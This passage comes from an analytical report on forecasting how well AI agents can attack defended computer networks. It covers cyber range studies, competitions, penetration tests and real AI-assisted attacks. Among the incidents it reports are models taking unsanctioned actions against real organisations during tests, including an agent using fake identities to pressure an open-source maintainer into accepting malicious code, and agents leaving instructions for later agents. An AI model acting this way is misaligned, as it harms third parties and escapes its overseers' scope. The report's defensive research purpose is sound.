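| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 | 4.6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 | 9.8 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.4 |

The researchers classified all ten enterprise runs as compromised and all ten military runs as defended or stalemates. If the networks were equally easy to attack, the chance of a split this extreme would be one in 92,000.

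Two of the classifications are debatable. The attacker captured two machines in one enterprise run and two in one military run, but only the enterprise run counts as a compromise. In the military run, the attacker broke in after the defender's session ended. Reversing both classifications would change the split to nine out of ten against one out of ten, which would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

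The split shows that the networks differ, but not how much the defenders contributed, because this study had no undefended runs. With Opus 4.6 defending the enterprise network, the attacker captured an average of 4.8 machines over six runs across the two studies, compared with 8.5 in April's two undefended sessions. Of the 28 ways to pick two of these eight results as the undefended ones, four give a difference at least this large, so chance alone would produce one about 14% of the time. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker averaged 10 machines over six runs, so there is no sign that alias2-mini helped.

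On the military network, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours in total, while every defended run ended within seven hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had stopped finding new approaches and were repeating old ones. That may be true, but in April the undefended attacker completed its takeover only in a session that lasted 22 hours. Several undefended runs with the June time limit would help settle the question.

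Balassone and colleagues credit the military network's layout, which strictly separates its sections. They found that defenders helped most by changing preset passwords before the attacker arrived. Quick detection mattered less. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and that attacker still went on to capture all 12 machines.

Much of what these tests measure is therefore last-minute hardening. A third condition, in which the defender prepares the network for 30 minutes and then leaves, would separate hardening from the effect of an active defender. Comparing this condition with the undefended one would give the effect of preparation, and comparing it with the fully defended one would give the effect of watching and responding. A forecast for a network that is already hardened needs only the second effect. Applying the full difference between the defended and undefended results would count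 the hardening twice.

### The trouble with one average discount

Opus 4.6 took over both networks when nobody defended them. With a defender, it succeeded in half of the 20 runs, winning every run on one network and none on the other. A 50% forecast would therefore have been bad for either network, and the result doesn't show that a defender halves an attacker's chances.

The average becomes more misleading when the attacker can try again. Three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) if every attempt had an independent 50% chance, but the chance for a randomly chosen network would stay at 50%, regardless of the number of attempts, if half of all networks always fell and the other half always held. Real networks probably lie somewhere in between. It is therefore better to estimate separate success rates for different kinds of network and defender, and judge which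 kind the target resembles.

A discount measured on one model may also not carry over to a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 40.6% to 13.3% on *CyberPersistBench* can be expressed as a loss of 27 points, as a success rate 0.33 times as high, or as odds 0.22 times as high. These descriptions are equivalent for Sol, but they give very different forecasts for a model that succeeds 95% of the time with the controls off:

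| Discount | Forecast with controls on |
|---|---|
| Subtract 27 points | 68% |
| Multiply the success rate by 0.33 | 31% |
| Multiply the odds by 0.22 | 81% |

A forecaster could choose between these rules by checking which one fits agents of different strengths best. A single model's results can't decide it.

### Protective software and simulated defenders

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks in these networks over three attempts. The other five completed between 6% and 15%.

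These figures don't show how much the protection reduced the agents' success, because the researchers did not run the same networks with it switched off. Agents could often recover after antivirus software removed their files, but they repeatedly triggered decoys and left warnings in the logs. A security team that read those warnings might have stopped attacks that the software alone did not.

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, studied AI agents that choose the settings of Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial endpoint protection product that detects and blocks attacks on individual machines. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco each chose settings in four experiments, which involved 20 attacks on an eight-machine laboratory network.

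The agents' choices made little difference to the number of recorded blocks. The product's own automation produced 98% of them in Claude's trials and 99% in the Cisco model's. In one trial, though, the agent's settings produced five of only seven blocks. All these figures count blocked actions and don't show whether the attacker reached its goal, so they don't give a success gap either.

The study is more useful as a warning about baselines. The automation blocked 111 actions on 18 May, before any agent had changed the settings, and 991 on 20 May with the same settings. If the researchers had tested without an agent on the first date and with one on the second, they might have credited the agent with a ninefold improvement. Alerts left over from earlier attacks also affected later ones, so after the second experiment the researchers began fully clearing alerts between runs. Alternating defended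 and undefended runs would also help, because a gradual change in the product would then affect both about equally.

### What it costs to defend

A defender who shuts down every server will stop most attacks, so a realistic test has to measure the disruption the defender causes. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, using a Swedish range with 37 virtual machines. Their attacker was an automated tool, not a language model. They ran it for two hours at a time and restored the network to the same state before each of 134 runs. The defenders could shut down machines or cut them off from other parts of the network.

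The researchers compared no defence, a fixed rule that reacted to every alert, and two agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties). Five people with experience in analysing logs also played the defender. The table gives average losses, in points based on each machine's importance, for runs with simulated staff at work. Of the two trained agents, it includes only the better one. One version of the attacker explored widely, and the other headed for a particular machine.

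| Defender | Wide attack: damage | Wide attack: cost of defence | Wide attack: total | Targeted attack: damage | Targeted attack: cost of defence | Targeted attack: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

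The fixed rule prevented 81% of the damage from the wide attack but caused so much disruption that its total cost exceeded that of doing nothing. People prevented slightly more damage at about a tenth of the cost, mainly because they were better at ignoring false alarms. Against the targeted attack, they prevented only 26% of the damage, and their total cost was about the same as that of doing nothing. The human averages are rough because they come from only three runs against the targeted attack and two against the wide one.

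The scoring weights also matter, because a bank that feared data theft more than a day offline would accept far more disruption than this scoring allows. But a team that has to keep a business running will usually hesitate to disconnect machines, which gives an attacker more freedom than the MHBench defenders did.

### Which way the errors point

Most of the shortcomings in these studies make defenders look more effective than they would be in practice. The defenders in the April and June studies had a 30-minute head start on the enterprise and military networks, with full access from the start. Real security teams also know their own networks, but an intruder may already be inside when they start looking. Balassone and colleagues describe their setup as a best case for the defence.

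The attackers were also easy to notice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it set off thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that their results probably overestimate detection. When defenders blocked the attacker, it sometimes went after the defender's machine, so the researchers put that machine off limits, a rule that a real intruder would not follow.

The attacker also had not been trained against these defenders. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the software in which Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents, reports a test of this kind, in which every defender did significantly worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that it had not faced before. The test was entirely simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real networks.

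An experienced human team might do better than these AI defenders. In one June run, the Opus 4.6 defender itself caused five incidents by hardening too aggressively.

Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Alias Robotics makes one of the defender models, CYBER RANGES supplied two of the networks, and Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero. Balassone and colleagues declare no competing interests, although several work for security companies. Their papers do include results unflattering to alias2-mini. They also list enough individual runs for readers to recalculate the headline figures, and these lists are a better basis for a forecast than the summaries.

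### Newer models and better tests

Opus 4.6, the attacker in both the April and June studies, is no longer among the strongest models. It got only about halfway through The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Astra models are stronger still.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to remain difficult because the same improvements in AI will help both defenders and attackers. Their experiments can't confirm this, since every defended run used the same attacker. The defender's ability did matter in the June results. On the enterprise network, the attacker captured about half as many machines when Opus 4.6 was defending as when alias2-mini was. To find out whether the two sides' improvements cancel out, testers would have to run an older and a newer attacker against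 an older and a newer defender, in all four combinations.

The research organisation RAND has argued for more tests with active defenders. In an earlier RAND study, people using the chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder hacking exercises, even with eight hours to work on them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

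Sperisen and colleagues conclude that exercises against passive targets are becoming too easy to be informative. Such exercises also ignore how AI helps defenders. The researchers acknowledge that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Testers should therefore report who the defenders were and what they could do, just as AISI reports a model's token budget.

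The ranges AISI used in mid-2026 still had no active defenders, and Zero Energy did not add any. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) describes a contest in which one AI system attacks a software flaw, another repairs it, and further attacks test whether the repair holds. This measures how well AI can fix software, not how well a team can stop an intruder already moving through a network.

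Forecasting how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against a staffed network therefore requires combining evidence from different settings. *CyberPersistBench* tested a fairly recent model against fixed controls only, while Nyberg and colleagues tested human defenders against a simpler attacker. The enterprise and military networks had AI on both sides, and the defenders' effect ranged from no visible benefit to a complete defence. A forecast for Astra should start with a similarly wide range and narrow it using what is known about the particular network and its defenders.

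## Checking against live networks: competitions, penetration tests and real attacks

Competitions, penetration tests and real attacks can help check forecasts made from cyber ranges, but each provides incomplete evidence. Competition organisers record each attempt and sometimes include human opponents, but they build the targets themselves. In a penetration test, a network's owner invites people to attack real systems, but the security staff usually don't try to stop them. Real attackers face whatever defences exist, but outsiders rarely learn how often the attacks fail.

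It helps to write down what a range result predicts before checking it against live networks. AISI's April result implied that AI could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. A break-in at a company with neglected security would fit that prediction, but it would not show whether AI could break into a bank with security staff on duty overnight. The December result implies that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over at least some hardened networks if nobody was monitoring them. To test that, a forecaster needs cases in which the target was hardened and the attacker had a model of similar strength.

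### Mayhem against machines and against people

In August 2016, the US military research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament without human players. Seven systems competed for 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, attack its opponents' copies and repair its own. A repair that broke the software lowered a system's whole score, because the scoring formula multiplied the other components by availability. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points. Communications of the ACM reports that the top score was less than 11% above the lowest.

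The defenders in the Grand Challenge were other machines. Mayhem then became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at the hacker conference DEF CON (DARPA, 2016). That year's tournament used the Grand Challenge's format, so Mayhem faced 14 human teams in a format it had already played.

Mayhem came last. It scored 72,047 points in the organisers' final table (LegitBS, 2016), which is 63% of the winner's score and 89% of the median human team's. It finished less than 2% behind the team in 14th place and was at times ahead of some human teams. The software was also new, so the stronger opponents may not explain the whole fall from first place to last. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the machines' tournament would have known that Mayhem was slightly better than six other programs, but not how it compared with people.

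Later AI entrants did no better at DEF CON for a long time. Anthropic entered Claude in the April 2025 qualifying round, where it solved no challenges. At the final that August, teams solved two challenges with major help from language models, which were little use on the others, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). Blue Water, a human team, won in 2026 with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. Georgia Tech, which had nine participants on the team, does not say how much AI the players used.

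Human teams have won every DEF CON final since 2016, so the lag from Mayhem's victory over other machines to an autonomous victory over the best human teams is right-censored, meaning that it is already more than ten years but its full length is unknown. It shouldn't be counted as ten years of failed attempts, because results from a contest that no AI system entered don't show how one would have done. The best human teams now also use AI, which makes them harder to beat than in 2016.

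### Other competitions

Easier competitions changed much faster. Include Security's staff attended the BSides San Francisco contest in 2025 and 2026. Only one team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, but 16 teams solved them all in 2026, and the top ten had automated the whole process. One of the staff, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place a year later.

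Results also depend on how hard and varied the challenges are. In one 2025 contest of 20 challenges, mostly in cryptography and reverse engineering, four of seven AI agents solved 19. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that the same agents then entered a broader contest of 62 challenges, where the best solved 20 and came 859th. Agents also did worse on new challenges in a study called CTFusion, solving an average of 6.3% of unreleased challenges in live contests, compared with 14.4% of those in a public benchmark. Some of the agents with web access had copied published answers to the public challenges.

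Most of these contests consist of fixed puzzles, and nobody interferes with a team while it works. They can show that a benchmark exaggerated an agent's skill, but not how a defender would affect the agent. The collegiate cyber defence competitions that Claude entered in 2025 come closer to testing this, because human attackers target each team's network while the team tries to keep its services running. Claude placed 10th of 28 teams in a qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional round. Both placings overstate its performance, because the organisers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams in the qualifier, and Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras in the regional round.

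Attackers in such contests have since adopted AI as well. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes attackers who relied heavily on AI agents to plan and carry out their work. One participant's agent installed malware on his own computer to find out what the malware did. If the attackers' tools change this much from year to year, a defender's placings in 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

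DARPA's second tournament, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved from purpose-built programs to real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reports that the systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal of August 2024 and 86% (54 of 63) in the final a year later. In the final they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. We can't calculate a success rate for those because nobody knows how many others the systems missed, and evidence from real networks has the same problem.

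### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and ten professionals the same live target, the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of which were reachable from the public internet. The university patches strictly, scans for weaknesses every month and runs a firewall on each machine. It requires intrusion detection and more advanced protection only for systems with moderate or high risk.

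Every tester received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, spread over four days. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models working in parallel, and a component that checks findings before submitting them. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They tested one version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 and another that combined several companies' models.

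Each valid finding's score was its technical complexity plus a severity weight, which ranged from 1 point for informational findings to 8 for critical ones. Testers lost part of the complexity score if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The table shows both versions of ARTEMIS, the professionals, and two existing agents that also ran on GPT-5.

| Tester | Place | Findings submitted | Valid findings |
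|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2nd | 11 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7th | 11 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11th | 7 | 4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15th | 5 | 4 |
| All ten professionals together | 1st to 13th | 71 | 69 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. Its better version would have come second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. But each version ran only once, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample is too small for firm statistical conclusions.

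False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. Only 3% of the professionals' submissions were invalid, compared with 18% for the better version of ARTEMIS and 45% for the other. The 18% is two reports out of eleven, so it may be bad luck. Fisher's exact test gives a 9% chance of a difference at least this large if that version was as reliable as the professionals. The 45% is too high to be plausibly due to chance. Include Security points out that capture-the-flag contests hide this weakness because a correct flag proves success immediately. On a real network, somebody has to check whether an apparent flaw is real, and sometimes whether the company meant the data to be public.

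Lin and colleagues' abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Cost per valid finding is a fairer measure. If the agents' costs were spread evenly over their 16 hours, the first ten hours cost about $66 per valid finding for the better version and $30 for the cheaper one. Ten professionals paid $60 an hour for ten hours would have cost about $87 per valid finding. These figures exclude the time people spent sorting out false reports or watching the agents.

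On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% when it ran in ARTEMIS and 45.9% when it ran in the simpler CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 came seventh, while CyAgent with the same model came last of the 15 testers that found anything. A forecast based on the Cybench scores would have predicted a near tie, because the benchmark did not measure the ability to keep a long search organised, which mattered most on a big network.

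The agents also failed in ways that newer models may not. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more difficulty noticing flaws than exploiting them. The experiment used models from 2025, so its results are closer to a minimum for current systems than to an estimate of their performance.

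The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them for safety. ARTEMIS therefore tested a real, reasonably maintained network without an active defender. Unlike on a range, testers earned points for separate flaws and did not have to take over the network. A repeat of the study could record every action that the staff would have blocked, by both the professionals and the agents. Without disrupting the university, this would give a rough estimate of how much the normal response would have cut each tester's score.

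### Alarms in a copy of AISI's own cloud

AISI ran a similar test on its own systems, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Several models spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the original but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, and one found a five-step path to other users' work for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and they have since closed the path.

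A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agents' activity, and a more advanced one recognised some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. The exercise did not test whether anyone would have acted on those warnings in time, but it shows that having monitoring software is poor evidence that somebody will notice an intruder. A forecaster filling in a "protective software" row for a real company should ask which product it uses and who reads the alerts.

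### XBOW's move to bug bounties

The company XBOW has dated results for its autonomous penetration tester from both test exercises and live targets, though most are self-reported. In August 2024, XBOW said that the system had solved 85% of 104 web security exercises created for the purpose, matching the best of the professionals it had hired for comparison. The system took 28 minutes, while the professionals had 40 hours. XBOW then used the system in bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their products. In June 2025, it announced that the system led the US leaderboard of the bug bounty platform HackerOne after submitting nearly 1,060 reports. By the end of July, the system had reached the top of the global leaderboard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

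XBOW's two announcements were about ten months apart, but that is the lag from artificial exercises to real products, not to actively defended ones. The organisations had invited the reports, and a bounty hunter can stop after proving that a flaw exists, without having to stay hidden or get any further. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submission, so the leaderboard does not show how many false positives the system produced. Leaderboards also reward volume, so a system that finds many ordinary flaws across hundreds of companies can outrank a person who finds one flaw in a product that everybody else had failed to break.

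### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believed the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, much as ARTEMIS reported flaws that did not exist.

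If "a small number" means between two and five, the attackers succeeded against 7% to 17% of their targets. This is one of the few real campaigns for which we have even an approximate number of attempts. The targets included large technology companies, banks and government agencies, most of which presumably had security teams. But Anthropic did not say which targets the attackers got into, so the successes may have been against the least protected ones.

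Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, almost seven months before it announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's undefended range. The lag between laboratory and field success therefore appears negative, but the two successes were of different kinds. The range required a full takeover without human help, while the spies could steer the model past obstacles, give up on difficult targets and count any useful access as a success. A forecaster has to match the degree of human involvement and the definition of success before calculating the lag.

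### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Google's Gemini breached three companies during one test. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, also during testing.

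These incidents confirm that models can break into real organisations without a person directing each step. They do not show that the models could overcome strong defences, because a model does not need to take a difficult route to finish its task when an easy one is available.

AISI's own incident has the most complete record. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

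These percentages measure how often a model tried something, not how often it succeeded. They are also less certain than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope.

The most serious attempts failed. In the worst one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The maintainer was in effect an active defender, and AISI notes that several attempts failed only narrowly and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. AISI's own security team noticed the agents' unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, through general monitoring of the institute's systems. Stopping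 everything then took about an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so an intruder that fast could have finished several times before a team with a three-day delay began to respond.

### A rise in attacks through familiar weaknesses

If AI had made attackers much more capable, we would expect more attacks. On 22 September 2026, Martin wrote in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that a comparable rise in attacks "has not yet been observed". Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported much the same situation on 3 November.

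Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the rise from September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software originally developed for authorised security testing. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for further activity.

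Both accounts can be right. The Record's statement compared attacks in general with the surge in patches, while the NCSC described only AI-assisted attacks. If criminals give agents work they used to do themselves, AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total stays level. The NCSC may also have needed time to recognise the pattern. Its announcement came 8 to 12 weeks after the rise began, depending on when in September that was. Someone resolving the question "Have AI-assisted attacks risen?" at the end of October would probably have answered no, and would have been wrong by the NCSC's later account.

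The NCSC's findings fit AISI's April conclusion about weakly defended systems. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and established security practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents were fast, exhaustive in their searches and cheap to run, but noisy and easy to detect. The agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. These findings provide little evidence about the prediction from Zero Energy, because probably few of the attackers had a model as strong as Astra and because the victims had neglected basic security.

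### Why counts of real attacks mislead

Attackers choose their targets, and most prefer weak ones. Suppose attackers with AI agents go after 1,000 organisations, 950 poorly defended and 50 well defended, and succeed against 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. They break into 190 poorly defended organisations and one well-defended one. The overall success rate is 19%, almost ten times the 2% that a forecaster needs for well-defended organisations. Those organisations make up only 0.5% of the victims, so treating that share as the success rate against them would make them look safer than they are.

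Unreported failures also inflate the apparent success rate. If all 191 successes in this example became public but only one in ten failures did, the apparent rate would be 70%. The rate could also look too low, because careless organisations may not notice break-ins, while a good security team records many of the attacks it stops. We can't tell which error is larger without knowing who reports what.

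Concluding anything from the absence of known victims is therefore risky. If AI agents had attacked 20 well-defended organisations and failed every time, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from 0% to 17%. If they had never attacked one, their success rate could be anything. Readers can rarely tell from news reports which of these is the case.

Targets also change in response to the tests. On the day AISI published its Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If many comply, models will succeed less often in the field than the range result suggested, even if that result was accurate when AISI measured it. A forecaster comparing range and field results should record when the organisations last changed their defences, as well as which model attacked them.

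### The access delay and the capability lag

Real attackers may also have weaker models than the testers do. The NCSC links the fall in attackers' costs partly to cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Anybody can download, modify and privately run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it. The best open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones.

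In mid-2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this gap by matching models with similar results and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because there are far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

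This access delay is separate from the capability lag, meaning the lag for the best models. What an observer of real attacks sees is roughly the sum of three intervals:

observed delay = capability lag + access delay + reporting delay.

Suppose the capability lag for a type of target is 5 months, the access delay is 4 to 7 months, and the reporting delay is 2 to 3 months. News of the first successful attack would then arrive 11 to 15 months after the undefended test. A forecaster who mistook this delay for the capability lag would overestimate the lag by a factor of two to three, and would be late to warn anyone whose enemies have the best models.

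The access delay also differs between attackers. The spies in the 2025 campaign used Anthropic's own product, so their delay was close to zero. A government that steals a model or develops its own may not have to wait for an open-weight release either. A criminal who depends on downloaded models has to wait, but can run them cheaply. By AISI's estimate, 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6, so the price of one attempt with the stronger model would pay for 71 with the weaker one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. The extra attempts would not help if the weaker model always got stuck at the same step.

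## Game agents from restricted matches to open play

Game-playing agents provide a first set of past cases for estimating a lag. A game always has an opponent, so no match is strictly an undefended test. The nearest equivalent is a win under favourable conditions, such as simplified rules or an opponent well below the world's best. The lag runs from the first such win to the first win over the best humans under full rules. If the second win hasn't happened yet, the lag is right-censored, as it is for Mayhem at DEF CON.

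### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from human experts' games and from playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

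The second match came about five months after the first. It lifted no restriction on the rules, because both matches used the full-sized board without a handicap. The opponent changed from a professional of the second-lowest of nine grades to a player of the highest grade, and DeepMind kept improving the program between the matches.

AlphaGo's 5–0 score against Fan leaves out half of their games. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, they played five slow games in the mornings and five fast ones in the afternoons, and the scientific paper counts only the slow ones. Fan won two of the fast games, so AlphaGo won eight of the ten, which is compatible with a true win rate from 44% to 97%. Its four wins in five games against Lee are compatible with a rate from 28% to 99%, so we can't tell from the scores whether AlphaGo did worse against Lee than against Fan.

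The end date of the lag depends on who counts as the best human player. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) calls AlphaGo the first program to defeat a world champion, but Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, was not ranked first that year. Ke Jie was, and AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017, which makes the lag 19 months. AlphaGo was probably strong enough to beat Ke earlier, since a version called Master had won 60 online games in a row against professionals by 4 January 2017.

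DeepMind kept the match against Fan secret until 27 January 2016, so outsiders had six weeks' warning before the first game against Lee, rather than five months.

Lee also had only five games to adapt to an unfamiliar style. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move so unusual that some players thought its human operator had made a mistake, DeepMind's David Silver recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The match therefore tested AlphaGo against a very strong opponent, but only to a small extent against an adaptive one.

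### The Dota 2 bot that played one against one

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI began with a one-on-one version, which some tournaments also use.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives an almost daily record of the bot's progress. On 8 July 2017, the bot barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester. On 7 August, it beat three current or former professionals, who all predicted that Sumail, the top one-against-one player, would work out how to beat it. Sumail lost 6–0 on 10 August and called the bot unbeatable. The next day it beat Dendi, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. The bot took 33 days to go from beating the semi-professional to beating Sumail, but again this interval reflects only a change from a weaker opponent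 to a stronger one.

OpenAI then let players at the championship try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of strategy that worked. In one, the player led a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. OpenAI published these results on 16 August, so within ten days the experts had both underestimated and overestimated the bot. OpenAI does not say how many games the bot lost, so the players' success rate cannot be calculated.

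The developers adapted as well. After a professional, Pajkatt, won a game by buying an unusual item early, OpenAI added the item to the bot's training. Sumail lost all six games against the current version of the bot, then won two of three against the previous day's version. The August victories therefore came from a series of programs that the developers kept repairing, not from one fixed agent. OpenAI expected to fix the new weaknesses in the same way, but thought the team game would need a system that could handle situations it had never encountered.

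### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the program for the team game, started with far more restrictions. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and the rules excluded several important parts of the game, including wards (devices that reveal hidden areas) and invisibility. OpenAI (2018) announced that the program had beaten amateur teams. OpenAI aimed to beat top professionals in August but warned that it might not succeed.

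In July, OpenAI lifted most of these restrictions and widened the choice of heroes to 18. Each team still had five indestructible couriers, which bring items to the heroes, instead of the usual one that opponents can kill. The table shows the program's main matches, from Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

| Date | Opponents | Games won–lost | Couriers |
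|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience members | 4–0 | Several |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Several |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | One |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | One |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | One |
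| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | One |

The two defeats in late August came at that year's International. OpenAI had switched to a single courier only six days before it reported the results, but it doubted in *The International 2018* (2018) that the switch was responsible. The program had already lost a private match to the top professionals of Team Secret with the old couriers in play, which supports OpenAI's view.

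OpenAI (2019) attributes the later victory over OG to eight times as much training compute. OpenAI had hoped to go from beating amateurs to beating top professionals in about two months, but it took ten. In that time, it stopped using fixed heroes, added the missing features and removed the extra couriers. It removed no major restriction on the rules in the last eight months, between the defeats and the victory.

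The program never played under full rules. OG and OpenAI Five chose from 17 heroes, while the normal game had 117, and a few items that let a player control several units were still banned. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams:

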